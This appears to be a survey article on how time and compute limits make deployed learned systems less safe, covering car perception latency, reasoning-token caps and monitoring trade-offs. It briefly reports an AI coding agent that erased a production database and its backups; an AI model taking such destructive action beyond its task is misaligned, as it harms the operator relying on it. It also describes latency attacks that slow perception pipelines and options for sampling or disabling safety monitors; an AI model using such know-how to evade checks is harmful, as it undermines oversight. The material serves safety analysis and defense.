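# Latency and compute budgets as sources of unsafe behavior in deployed learned systems

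## Time and compute limits in deployed systems

A learned system is software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the vision software in a driverless car and a language model that answers customers or runs programs on their behalf. Once deployed, a learned system must produce its outputs within a certain time and at a cost its operator can afford. Developers and operators often meet these limits by making the system do less computation or fewer checks. Either change can make the system less safe, and so can missing a limit.

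Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated optical fiber production with a language model deciding after each quality measurement whether to accept or reject the sample. For one sample, the evidence put the probability that the fiber was good at about 0.9998. When asked for an immediate answer, the model rejected it. When allowed to reason first, the model correctly accepted it, but the answer came after the controlling program's 2.1-second limit, so the program used its fallback, the preset action for late answers, and rejected the sample. Wasting a piece of fiber does little harm, but missing a time limit in this way is dangerous when the late answer is an instruction to brake or to stop a program that is deleting files.

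### Basic terms

*Latency* is the time from an input's arrival to the system's output or action. *Tail latency* is the latency of the slowest few percent of cases, often measured at the 99th percentile, the time that 99 cases in 100 stay under. The tail usually matters more for safety than the average does. *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso's article on large web services, lists mundane causes such as programs competing for the same processor cores and memory, and background tasks starting at a bad moment. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, notes that caches and memory hierarchies similarly make running times vary in the control software of cars and other machines. Tasks with many steps are more likely to be delayed by a slow one. Suppose one model call in a hundred is slow, and an agent (a model that carries out a task through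 a series of actions) needs a hundred calls. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one slow call is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A *deadline* is the time after which an output is useless or dangerous, even if correct. A control loop may tolerate some missed deadlines because it repeats many times. Engineers can therefore require that at least *m* of every *k* consecutive runs finish on time. Xu and colleagues use this rule instead of requiring every run to finish on time. They also note that a miss may matter far less during steady motion than during a sharp correction.

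The *compute budget* is the amount of computation allowed for one decision, measured in tokens, operations, seconds or money. A *token* is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A *reasoning model* is a language model that produces internal reasoning tokens before its response. According to OpenAI, this helps the model plan, consider alternatives and solve harder multi-step problems. The model's *reasoning budget* is the number of reasoning tokens it may produce before it must answer.

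A *monitor* is a separate model, probe or rule that evaluates another model's inputs, outputs or actions. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Monitors also take time to run, so designers must decide in advance what happens when one does not finish. A system that lets the output through *fails open*, and one that blocks it *fails closed*. A chat service that fails closed leaves a user without an answer, which is usually only an annoyance. The choice is less clear for a moving car, because the car keeps moving when it receives no new command.

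### Where the time goes

Response time has five parts. Sensing comes first: a camera has to capture and transfer an image, or a software agent has to receive a screenshot or a log. The input may then wait in a queue while the processor serves something else. Inference is the model's own computation. Checking is the time a monitor takes, and acting is the time the brakes, the robot arm or the network needs to carry out the command. The system can prevent a harm only if

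sensing + queue + inference + checking + acting < time until harm.

Delays outside inference are easy to undercount because model developers mostly measure inference. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response latency, which ends when the model's answer arrives, from action age, which ends when the action takes effect. In one example, a model playing the game Snake observes a state in which turning left is safe, and answers "left" 824 milliseconds later. The game advances every 667 milliseconds, so by then the snake has moved down a row, and the same turn runs it into a fatal object.

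The time available before harm also varies. *Zhuyi* (2022), a method for estimating how fast a car's perception must run, searches for the longest latency at which the car still avoids each nearby road user, with an allowance for confirming that an obstacle is real. That latency changes from moment to moment as the car and the other road users move, so the system must respond in time in each case. A system that responds in 0.3 seconds on average still fails to prevent a harm one second away whenever its response takes longer than a second.

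Software can do damage on a similar timescale. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task and erased a company's production database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. A monitor that ran alongside such an agent and needed ten seconds for each judgment would have reported after the last backup was gone. This is an *asynchronous* check, one that runs while or after the system releases its output. A *synchronous* check must finish before the release, so the deletion could not start until the check ended, but every harmless action would have to wait too.

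Some harms grow for as long as a wrong decision stays in force. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, give the example of a call-center recorder that should pause while a customer reads out card details. The recorder keeps running under the old decision until a new answer arrives. They also derive the effect of delay on a model that is never wrong. If the application runs for *H* seconds, divided into *K* successive stretches that each have one correct decision, and every answer takes effect *L* seconds late (with *L* shorter than any stretch), the correct decision is in force for only 1 − *KL*/*H* of the time. With ten stretches in two minutes and a delay of three seconds, that is 75%.

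### From tokens to seconds

For a reasoning model, inference is usually the part that grows. A language model produces its output one token after another, so the time it takes is roughly the number of tokens divided by the speed in tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 40 seconds. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for developers who use its hosted models, gives the slightly fuller version:

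total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × tokens generated).

The time to first token covers processing the prompt and any wait before generation starts. Each prompt token adds little time, while each generated token adds much more, whether or not the user sees it.

The formula can also be used to calculate a reasoning budget from a deadline. If the limit is 2.1 seconds, as on the fiber line, and a model takes half a second to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens per second, the remaining 1.6 seconds allow 80 tokens, or a few sentences, including the answer. Checking and acting must also fit within those 1.6 seconds. If the monitor is a reasoning model that also writes 2,000 tokens, a synchronous check adds another 40 seconds.

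The speed also varies with traffic. A server handles many requests together, and Microsoft warns that short calls can wait for longer ones in the same batch. If heavy traffic halves the speed of each request, the same model takes 80 seconds instead of 40 to do the same reasoning on the same prompt, and may miss a time limit that it meets when traffic is light.

### Four responses to a tight limit

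When total time or compute use comes too close to the limit, the system can answer late, reason less, use a smaller model, or weaken or skip a check.

If nobody plans for the limit, the system answers late, and something else takes effect in the meantime. On the fiber line, it is a rejection. In the games of Pan and colleagues, the previous command stays active, so a character who was running toward an enemy keeps running. Xu and colleagues describe two common rules for control software, repeating the last command or setting the command to zero, and either would be wrong in some situations.

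A developer can make a model reason less by choosing a lower effort setting or imposing a hard cap. A cap can lead to *truncation*, which means stopping the model's reasoning at a limit before it would have stopped by itself. Anthropic's developer advice, *Reducing latency*, recommends low effort for time-sensitive applications and, where appropriate, a hard maximum on response length.

The same page suggests a faster model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when speed is critical. OpenAI likewise points developers who want the lowest cost and latency to a smaller model than the one it recommends for most reasoning work. An operator can also keep the model and compress it, for example by *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. In a car or a robot, memory limits alone may rule out the most accurate network.

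Finally, operators can save time and compute on safety checks. Microsoft's hosted service runs prompts and responses through a set of classifiers that look for harmful content. According to Microsoft's guide, this filtering increases both safety and latency, and turning it off might be worth exploring for certain lower-risk uses. Less drastic options include a monitor that uses less compute, a monitor that reads only a sample of the traffic, or a time limit on the check, which may expire before the check finishes when load is heavy.

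Late answers, shorter reasoning, smaller models and weaker checks are not always unsafe. Many questions need no reasoning, and a small model may be good enough for a narrow job. Late answers show up in the latency figures that operators watch. The other three improve those figures, so operators need another way to detect any loss of safety.

### Why tests without a clock miss the problem

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares this synchronous setup with a real-time one. In a synchronous environment, the agent reasons without a time limit, and the state changes only after it acts. In a real-time environment, the state changes at a fixed interval, even if the agent has no action ready. The paper measures this interval in tokens, which keeps the test independent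 of the hardware. If the interval is long enough, the real-time environment becomes equivalent to the synchronous one, so tests that pause the environment cover only the special case in which the agent never runs out of time.

A test that pauses the environment while the system computes does not show what happens when time runs out. No answer can be late. Because long reasoning carries no penalty, testers have no reason to try the shorter budget that the operator will set later, or the smaller model that will take over when the servers are busy. A monitor that judges stored transcripts always finishes, so the test never shows whether the deployed system would fail open or closed. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) report in *Gym-Anything-RT* that agents often take more than ten seconds to choose a single action, while the usual benchmarks for computer use wait for them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score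 Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions startup prompts and countdown links that can disappear before an agent acts. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) observes that paused tests could rank a careful but slow agent above a quicker one that would beat it once time counts.

Reporting accuracy and latency as two separate numbers does not fully repair this. Barazandeh and colleagues explain why with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 more than the fallback on average, and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying the two suggests a gain of 0.1 per decision. But a model may well be slowest on the cases where its answer helps most. If late answers are worth 0.35 and punctual ones 0.05, the average is still 0.2, yet the system delivers only half of 0.05, or 0.025. In general, when every answer is valid, the overestimate is

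*t* × (1 − *t*) × (mean value of late answers − mean value of punctual answers),

where *t* is the share that arrives in time; here 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. Only a test that records the value and the arrival time of each answer together can detect the error. This matters for any safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, if its evidence comes from paused tests.

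### Which limits can move

Operators choose many of the limits that can look like fixed properties of a system. Cost limits are the clearest example. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and each monitor call costs a tenth of a cent. Monitoring every request would cost $10,000 a day, while monitoring 1% of them would cost $100 and leave 99% unchecked. The operator could pay for full monitoring, though it may have good reasons not to.

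Users' patience also sets a softer limit than it seems to. *The Tail at Scale* says a service feels fluid if it responds within about 100 milliseconds, and Lin and Wang report that people who act on a system's output while the situation changes tolerate delays from under a second to a few seconds. A voice assistant that pauses for ten seconds will lose users. But a designer can show progress or stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Streaming shortens the wait for the first words without changing the total time, so a monitor that needs the complete answer finishes after the user has begun to read. For a software agent, the limit is nearly always soft, because a risky command, such as deleting a database, can usually wait for a check.

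Some deadlines are set by physical events, such as a chemical reaction that has to stop after 35 seconds or a moving car approaching a pedestrian. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi traveling at 17 mph in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who had stepped out between two stationary vehicles, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her and braked to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The preliminary report names no cause, so the crash is not evidence that the computer was slow. But the car had to detect the child and brake between the moment she came into view and the moment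 it reached her path. *COLA* (2023), an analysis of latency in driverless cars, explains that the allowed latency depends on speeds and distances, and is much shorter when a pedestrian is hidden until the last moment. An operator can make the car respond faster or drive more slowly past a line of stopped vehicles, but cannot add to the time available at a given speed and distance.

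## Perception that arrives too late

A car keeps moving while its software computes. If it travels at speed *v*, the system takes time *t* to respond, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*, the car stops after

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² covers 225/12 = 18.75 m while braking, and faster software cannot reduce that distance. Each 100 ms of latency before braking adds 1.5 m. A car that responds in 200 ms therefore needs 21.75 m to stop, and one that responds in 300 ms needs 23.25 m.

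A braking car sheds much of its speed in the last few meters, so the extra 1.5 m matters more than it seems. Suppose a pedestrian stands 21.75 m ahead. The 200 ms car stops just in time, but the 300 ms car reaches the pedestrian at √(2 × 6 × 1.5), or about 4.2 m/s. It would have stopped in time if it had started at 14.4 m/s, so a slightly lower speed makes up for the extra 100 ms. In a 2018 crash, an Uber test car's software delayed braking by a full second to rule out a false alarm. Making up for that much extra delay in this example would require slowing to about 10.4 m/s.

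### Scoring a detector against the present

Perception is the part of driving software that turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions. Its central component is usually an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in an image. Researchers traditionally test detectors by comparing these boxes with the correct boxes for the same stored image, ignoring how long the detector takes. On the road, the objects have moved by the time the detector finishes.

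Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a score that includes this effect, which they call streaming accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Video frames arrive at a fixed rate, and the testers know the true boxes for each one.
2. The detector works at its own pace. Each finished result goes into a buffer and stays there until the next one replaces it.
3. Whenever a frame arrives, the test reads the buffer and compares its contents with the true boxes of that new frame.

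Suppose frame *i* arrives at time *t*ᵢ with true state *y*ᵢ, and the detector finishes its *j*th prediction at time *s*ⱼ. The test pairs each *y*ᵢ with the latest prediction for which *s*ⱼ < *t*ᵢ and computes the usual accuracy score on all the pairs.

If a detector needs 100 ms per image and frames arrive every 33 ms, it finishes processing the frame from time 0 at 100 ms. In testing, that result is then scored against the world at 133, 167 and 200 ms, because the next result is not ready before 200 ms. The boxes are therefore up to 200 ms old, twice the detector's latency, so the time a model takes for one image understates how old its information can get. *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out the same factor of two.

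Li and colleagues applied the score to 24 driving videos from two US cities, recorded at 30 frames per second. They used average precision (AP), the standard measure for detectors, which here runs from 0 to 100. AP is higher when a detector finds more real objects and adds fewer false ones, and a detected box is correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough. A strong detector, Hybrid Task Cascade, scored 38.0 offline and 6.2 in the streaming test. For small objects, which are often distant, its AP fell from 17.0 to 0.9.

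| Detector | Image scale | Time per frame | Streaming AP | Streaming AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade | full | 700 ms | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| RetinaNet | one fifth | 31 ms | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | half | 57 ms | 12.0 | 1.0 |

A common rule for real-time systems is to choose a detector that finishes each frame before the next one arrives. RetinaNet meets that rule but does no better than the much slower Hybrid Task Cascade, because it has to shrink the image so much that small objects disappear. Hybrid Task Cascade detects those objects, but its output gives their positions from most of a second earlier. Mask R-CNN at half scale misses some small objects and has some delay, but its combined loss is smaller. The best detector size depends on the hardware and on how fast things move, so these results do not establish that a medium-sized detector is always the right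 choice, but they do show that neither offline accuracy nor speed alone is enough to identify the best one.

Some of the delay came from preparing images for the neural network. Many detectors resized and normalized images on the CPU, an arrangement that suits bulk processing of stored images. Moving that step to the graphics processor (GPU) saved 21 ms and raised Mask R-CNN's score from 10.6 to 12.0.

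### Waiting and forecasting

Li and colleagues recovered part of the loss without changing the detector. One way they did this was to let the processor wait for a newer frame. Suppose a detector takes 50 ms and frames arrive every 33 ms. When it finishes its first frame, the newest one available is already 17 ms old. If the detector starts on that frame at once, it finishes at 100 ms with information that is 67 ms old. If it waits for the frame at 67 ms, it finishes at 117 ms with information that is only 50 ms old. Choosing when to wait raised the score from 12.0 to 13.0.

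Forecasting helped more, raising the score from 13.0 to 16.7. The system links each object's boxes across successive results, estimates how the object is moving, and shifts the box to where the object should be now. This takes less than 2 ms because it handles only box coordinates. Forecasting also made a slower, more accurate detector worthwhile, and with a larger input image the score reached 17.8. In a simulation with unlimited GPUs, the score rose only to 20.3, little more than half of the offline 38.0. Extra GPUs let the system start on every frame but don't shorten the time each frame takes.

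Later detectors narrowed the gap. For *StreamYOLO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) started with an accurate detector that ran faster than the frame rate, so its results were always exactly one frame late. Training it to predict the next frame's boxes raised its score by 4.7 points. They also found that the loss from delay grows with driving speed and disappears when the car is stationary.

StreamYOLO always predicts one frame ahead, which works only while the detector keeps up with incoming frames. In *DaDe*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2022) slowed the processor by running up to three models on it at once. Their detector uses the delay it has just measured to choose how far ahead to predict.

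| Mean delay | Detector without forecasting | StreamYOLO | DaDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 31.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 39 ms | 23.0 | 29.1 | 29.8 |
| 63 ms | 19.2 | 25.7 | 27.2 |

Adapting the forecast helped by 1.5 points at the longest delay, but the extra 39 ms of delay between the first row and the last still lowered DaDe's score by 9.5 points.

More recent work has extended the test beyond boxes in a flat image. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) applies it to 4D panoptic segmentation, which assigns each measured point a class and an object identity that persists over time. Peng and colleagues tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from six cameras. One of them, BEVFormer, scored 31.0 on a fast desktop GPU and 7.4 on an older one, where it processed only one image every three seconds. A simpler detector, BEVDet, fell from 28.9 to 25.4. Because the ranking reversed on the slower GPU,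 an operator who tests on a workstation may pick the wrong model for the car.

On the Jetson AGX Orin, a chip for robots and vehicles, Peng and colleagues' own detector scored 35.3, about 80% of its offline score, while processing fewer than two images per second. Their comparison of remedies separates the effect of forecasting from that of speed. Holding each result until the next one arrived gave a score of 30.4. Simple forecasting, which moved every object along at its estimated velocity, gave 33.1. This was nearly as high as the 33.4 from a version with software acceleration, which ran at 3.4 images per second.

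The system has to see an object before it can estimate the object's motion, a limit on forecasting that these averages do not show. A forecast can correct the position of a car that has been in view for seconds, but not that of a child who has just stepped out from behind a van. For such a hazard, forecasting does not reduce the *vt* term in the stopping-distance formula.

### Errors that change the braking decision

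Average precision also treats equal box errors the same, whether the object is a parked car across the street or a pedestrian in the lane. For safety, it matters more whether the error changes what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses the planner, the software that chooses the car's action, to decide where accurate perception is needed.

The system first runs a low-compute detector on a low-resolution image, and the planner chooses an action, such as maintaining speed or braking hard. The system then inserts hypothetical objects at different positions and checks whether the action would change. For a braking controller, the positions where it would change form a corridor ahead of the car, whose length depends on speed. The system examines that part of the image at high resolution, along with any detected objects that already justify the current action. If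 this examination changes the action, the system repeats the process.

On three driving datasets, this method used 22% to 27% of the pixels and led to the same action as a full high-resolution pass on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. Pham and colleagues also prove that the actions match exactly for certain planners if the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one and the crops cover the relevant area. Real images meet these conditions only approximately.

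This is good evidence that a system can do much less perception work without changing most decisions, but weaker evidence about safety. The baseline is what the high-resolution detector would have done, including its mistakes, and pixel count only roughly predicts latency. At 30 frames per second, the remaining 2% amounts to one differing frame every 1.7 seconds if the differences are evenly spread, and the next frame would usually correct each one. If several occur in a row while a pedestrian is crossing, the car may brake late.

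### Why running time depends on the scene

A detector's neural network usually performs the same calculations on every image of a given size, but the amount of computation in later steps can vary from image to image. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates with a procedure called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. In the worst case it compares every pair, so going from 100 candidate boxes to 1,000 raises the number of comparisons from 4,950 to 499,500, about a hundredfold.

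Actual running time often grows more slowly. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of inputs that slow neural networks down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that running time depends on how many boxes the software filters out beforehand and how well the hardware handles the comparisons in parallel.

The tracker comes next, following each object from frame to frame so that the driving software can estimate speeds. For every frame, a typical tracker predicts where each known object should be, compares those predictions with the new detections, and finds the best overall matching. With *T* tracked objects and *D* detections, there are *T* × *D* pairs to compare, and the matching can take time proportional to the cube of the larger number. Trackers also keep an object for a while after it disappears, in case it was only hidden, so a burst of false detections can slow the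 tracker for many frames.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary crowding slows object tracking. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a common tracker called ByteTrack took 2.35 ms per frame when the detector supplied about six objects and 3.06 ms when a different detector supplied about 23, a small difference compared with the 33 ms between frames. A larger delay came from another tracker, BoT-SORT, which first corrects for the camera's motion. This step took about 12 to 21 ms regardless of the number of objects. BoT-SORT and the slowest detector together missed 70% of their 33 ms deadlines, even under a disturbance that barely changed the typical running time. Engineers can find a fixed delay like this with an ordinary timing test, but a delay that appears only in rare, crowded scenes is easier to miss.

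Conditions outside the image also affect the running time. Jo and colleagues report that their hardware slowed to 70% of its normal speed at 90°C and lost up to half its performance at 100°C. Systems that combine several sensors may have to wait for the slowest one. A detector that keeps up on a cool test bench may fall behind in a hot car whose computer is also running lane detection and traffic-light recognition.

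Software that assumes its data arrives at regular intervals can fail when it doesn't. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Data-flow Availability*, studied 189 timing bugs in seven open-source robotics and driving projects, and found that most came from a mismatch in time between the software's data and the physical world. In 103 of the bugs, the developers had left out a timing check or specified it wrongly. One mapping program estimated a robot's velocity by dividing its change in position by the time between two laser scans. When two scans arrived almost together, the program divided by nearly zero, so an error of one centimeter over one millisecond would appear as a speed of 10 m/s. The developers eventually made the program drop scans less than a millisecond apart. Forecasting relies on the same kind of division, so a system that uses it to compensate for delay needs accurate timestamps.

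### When a missed deadline matters

Suppose a car follows another at the same speed with a comfortable gap, and its perception misses one 33 ms cycle. The car repeats its last command. If the right command differed by 0.1 m/s², the car's speed is off by about 0.003 m/s, and the next cycle corrects it.

If perception misses its deadline in the cycle when the lead car brakes hard, braking starts 33 ms later, which adds half a meter to the stopping distance at 15 m/s. Ten misses in a row at that moment add five meters, while ten scattered over a minute of steady driving may add nothing. The percentage of missed deadlines is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is reported with the length of the longest run of misses and the situations in which they occurred.

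Processing delay and danger may be related, because the scenes with the most objects to process are often those where someone is likely to step into the road. The small differences that Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues measured suggest that this effect can be minor in a well-designed pipeline. But an overall miss rate cannot rule it out, so engineers should measure misses separately during hard braking and in crowded scenes.

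Xu and colleagues propose measuring how missed deadlines change the car's path. They calculate the path the system would follow if it met every deadline and compare it with the paths that different patterns of misses would produce. The system counts as safe if the greatest deviation from the first path stays below a set tolerance. They argue that the usual requirement of stability is too weak, since a stable controller eventually returns the car to its lane but may let it swerve out first. Checking every pattern is impractical because even 30 control cycles allow 2³⁰, or about a billion. Their methods instead calculate an upper limit on the deviation, which may exceed the true worst case but never falls below it.

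Designers also have to decide what to do when a calculation runs past its cycle. The scheduler can let it finish and skip the next one, or stop it and start the next one on time. For perception, the choice matters most when the overload lasts. If every image in a crowded scene takes slightly more than one cycle to process, stopping each late calculation leaves the car with no new detections. Letting each one finish gives the car older detections at half the normal rate, which is usually better.

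### Inputs that slow perception down

If a perception system takes longer to run when it detects more objects, an attacker can try to delay its output by creating false ones. Researchers call this a latency attack. The attacks that Gu, Gao and colleagues survey include changes to the digital image, patterns projected into the scene, and messages sent between vehicles.

An attack called Overload increased the processing time for a single image by up to ten times. SlowTrack, which targets the tracker as well as the detector, slowed a whole camera pipeline by 28 times on average. In a driving simulator, it caused crashes in about 95% of runs, against about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowPerception, which uses a projector, caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 37.5 m in that time, twice its braking distance.

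The largest figures usually describe one stage of the pipeline. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor *A*, then the whole pipeline slows by a factor of

1 + *f* × (*A* − 1).

SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage by about 454 times and the whole pipeline by 28 times, which is consistent with a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's time. A slowdown causes a missed deadline only if it exceeds the pipeline's spare time. If a pipeline normally takes 20 ms, including 2 ms for the tracker, and its deadline is 33 ms, the tracker can take up to 15 ms without causing a miss. An attacker therefore has to slow the tracker by more than 7.5 times.

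Newer detectors avoid part of the problem by learning to produce a single box per object. They do not need non-maximum suppression, so their running time hardly depends on the scene. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested three of them and found that attacks changed detector time by no more than 1%. The false objects still reached the tracker, which became the vulnerable stage. At a standard attack strength, with changes too faint for a person to see, the pipeline with ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33 ms deadlines. At four times that strength, one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

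These experiments assume an attacker who knows the exact model and can alter the digital image between the camera and the detector. Someone with that much access to a car's software could probably do worse things more easily. An attack from the roadside would need less access, but it would have to work through a real camera, at changing distances and in changing light.

Some attacks have also proved fragile in tests. EVADE, by Gu, Gao and colleagues, re-evaluated four published attacks on non-maximum suppression across 15 detectors and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not carry over between versions or sizes of the same detector, and fixed patterns meant to work on any image failed on another driving dataset. EVADE also concluded that, with suppression running on a GPU, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 ms. This is an estimate for each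 platform, based on separate timing tests and known limits on the number of boxes, not a measurement of each attack. It also leaves out attacks on trackers, which produced the most serious simulated crashes.

Large slowdowns also tend to be easy to notice. One attack, Groundswell, raised latency from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. At a weaker setting, the detector still found 64%, and latency rose only to 24.0 ms, within the 30 ms limit that Groundswell's developers had chosen. A system that watches for sudden changes in the number of detected objects could notice the stronger attack, though the car would still need a safe way to stop. The survey's comparison of perception attacks includes no full test on public roads. Engineers can test for this plausible risk, but the simulated crash rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would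 succeed in traffic.

### Caps on the number of objects

The most direct defense is to limit how many objects enter a compute-intensive stage. In one widely used detection package, a setting restricts how many boxes come out of non-maximum suppression. EVADE lowered it from 300 to 10, and under attack the number of boxes fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. The lower limit reduces the tracker's work in each frame, but suppression takes as long as before because it compares all the candidates before the limit applies. To protect that stage, the limit has to apply before the comparisons start.

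TrackShield, a defense that the survey describes, limits the number of objects that each matching step in the tracker receives. It sets each limit at the 99th percentile of the number seen in normal driving data. The SlowTrack attack had raised tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 ms. The limits alone reduced it to 12.6 ms, and also removing tracks that looked false reduced it to 6.3 ms. Together, the two measures cut the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7% and added about 1 ms per frame. The tracker's accuracy, however, did not recover from the attack. In another tracker, which compares the appearance of every detection before the limits apply, the tracking stage still took almost 11 seconds under attack.

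A limit on detections per frame also applies when nobody is attacking. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues placed one between the detector and the tracker and measured how many detections from unaltered video it kept. For the detector that reported the most objects, a limit of 40 kept 97% of detections but reduced the attack's slowdown only from 1.08 to 1.07 times. A limit of 10 reduced the slowdown to 1.01 times but kept only 42% of detections. The attack at this strength caused no missed deadlines with that tracker, so the stricter limit would have discarded more than half of the detections without preventing any missed deadlines.

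Their limit keeps the detections with the highest confidence. On a crowded street, it may drop a distant or half-hidden pedestrian, and an attacker who knows the rule could try to give false objects higher confidence than real ones. A limit could instead favor objects that would change the braking decision, using the kind of test that Pham and colleagues apply to image regions. That ranking would also take time, and it would have to finish before the deadline that the limit is meant to help meet.

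## Reasoning cut off before an answer

A cap on a reasoning model's output cuts off whatever the model would have written last, which is usually the answer.

Operators usually have to limit how long a model reasons. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that, on some prompts, kept reasoning until they filled their context, the amount of text a model can hold at once. The testers therefore made the models stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. Generating that many tokens at 50 per second takes more than ten minutes, so a service with a deadline needs a much lower limit, which will cut off many chains of reasoning.

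### Four ways to limit reasoning

The most direct limit is a hard token cap. Anthropic's developer guide *adaptive thinking* explains that the company's cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a cap sized for responses without reasoning is often too small once the model reasons. OpenAI returns a capped response with the status "incomplete". The response may contain no visible answer, although the operator still pays for the reasoning, and OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. In the forum post *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer describes a model that used its entire default limit of 2,048 tokens on reasoning and left the chat application without an answer.

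An operator can instead interrupt the reasoning and force an answer. The software closes the reasoning section, adds a cue to answer now, and gives the model a few more tokens to state a conclusion. Qwen3's standard cue mentions limited time. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", includes a version without the cue in case the mention of time affects the answer.

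Training takes more work but lets the model finish by itself. Developers teach the model to write shorter chains of thought by rewarding correct answers that use fewer tokens. An operator who cannot retrain a model can choose a lower effort setting, though Anthropic calls this soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a particular token count. Stating a budget in the prompt can fail altogether. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 did not keep to budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens when told to finish within 100 tokens of each.

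The remaining option is to turn reasoning off so that the model starts its answer immediately. Some recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, do not allow this.

### What a hard cap costs

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and off under the same caps. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. They split the accuracy with reasoning on into two parts:

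accuracy = *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *c*,

where *F* is the share of chains that finish within the cap, *a* is the accuracy of the responses that finish, and *c* is the accuracy of those that hit the cap. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the chains finished, and 99.0% of those led to the right answer. Of the 62.6% that hit the cap, 31.8% did. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. With reasoning off, the same model scored 93.1% and used only 152 tokens on average.

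If the cap had cut off only 40% of the chains and the two accuracies had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been 0.6 × 99.0% + 0.4 × 31.8%, or about 72%. Setting the formula equal to 93.1% and solving for *F* shows that about 91% of the chains would have to finish for reasoning to match the direct answer. This estimate is rough because *a* and *c* change with the cap. Easy problems probably have shorter chains and finish first, so the other chains would not necessarily have reached 99.0% accuracy if they had finished. In the tests, the two modes reached equal accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

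The 31.8% figure favors the capped model. When a response hit the cap, the testers' software searched the unfinished text for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number. An ordinary chat service would have returned the unfinished response.

Larger models did worse under the same cap because they wrote longer chains. Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% with reasoning off and 18.4% with reasoning on at 512 tokens, where fewer than 1% of its chains finished. An operator who upgrades to a stronger model and keeps the old cap can therefore lose accuracy.

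Reasoning helps more on harder problems but also takes more tokens. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level math problems. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 54.8% with reasoning and 68.4% without. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, it scored slightly higher with reasoning, at 71.0% compared with 68.6%.

They also tried reserving tokens for the answer. For 106 of the harder problems, whose reasoning all hit a 1,024-token cap, extracting an answer from the unfinished text gave 10.4% accuracy. Passing the same text back to the model with reasoning off, and allowing it 256 more tokens to answer, gave 35.8%. Some of that gain may come from the additional tokens, but the result suggests that a hard cap wastes useful work the model has already done.

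### When part of a chain is worse than none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested four larger models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They first measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then capped it at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. In one condition the model reasoned normally. In others, a prompt told it to reason only in code, only in comments, or in both, or to answer without reasoning.

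At 30% of its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 7% of the problems when it reasoned and 47% when told not to. At 50%, it solved 17% and 53%, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash, at 10%, solved 17% with reasoning and 67% without. Shortening had little effect on Grok 4.1, which solved 83% at 10% of its usual length and 97% at 70%. The form of the reasoning also mattered. At 30%, Gemini solved 43% when reasoning in code and none when reasoning in comments.

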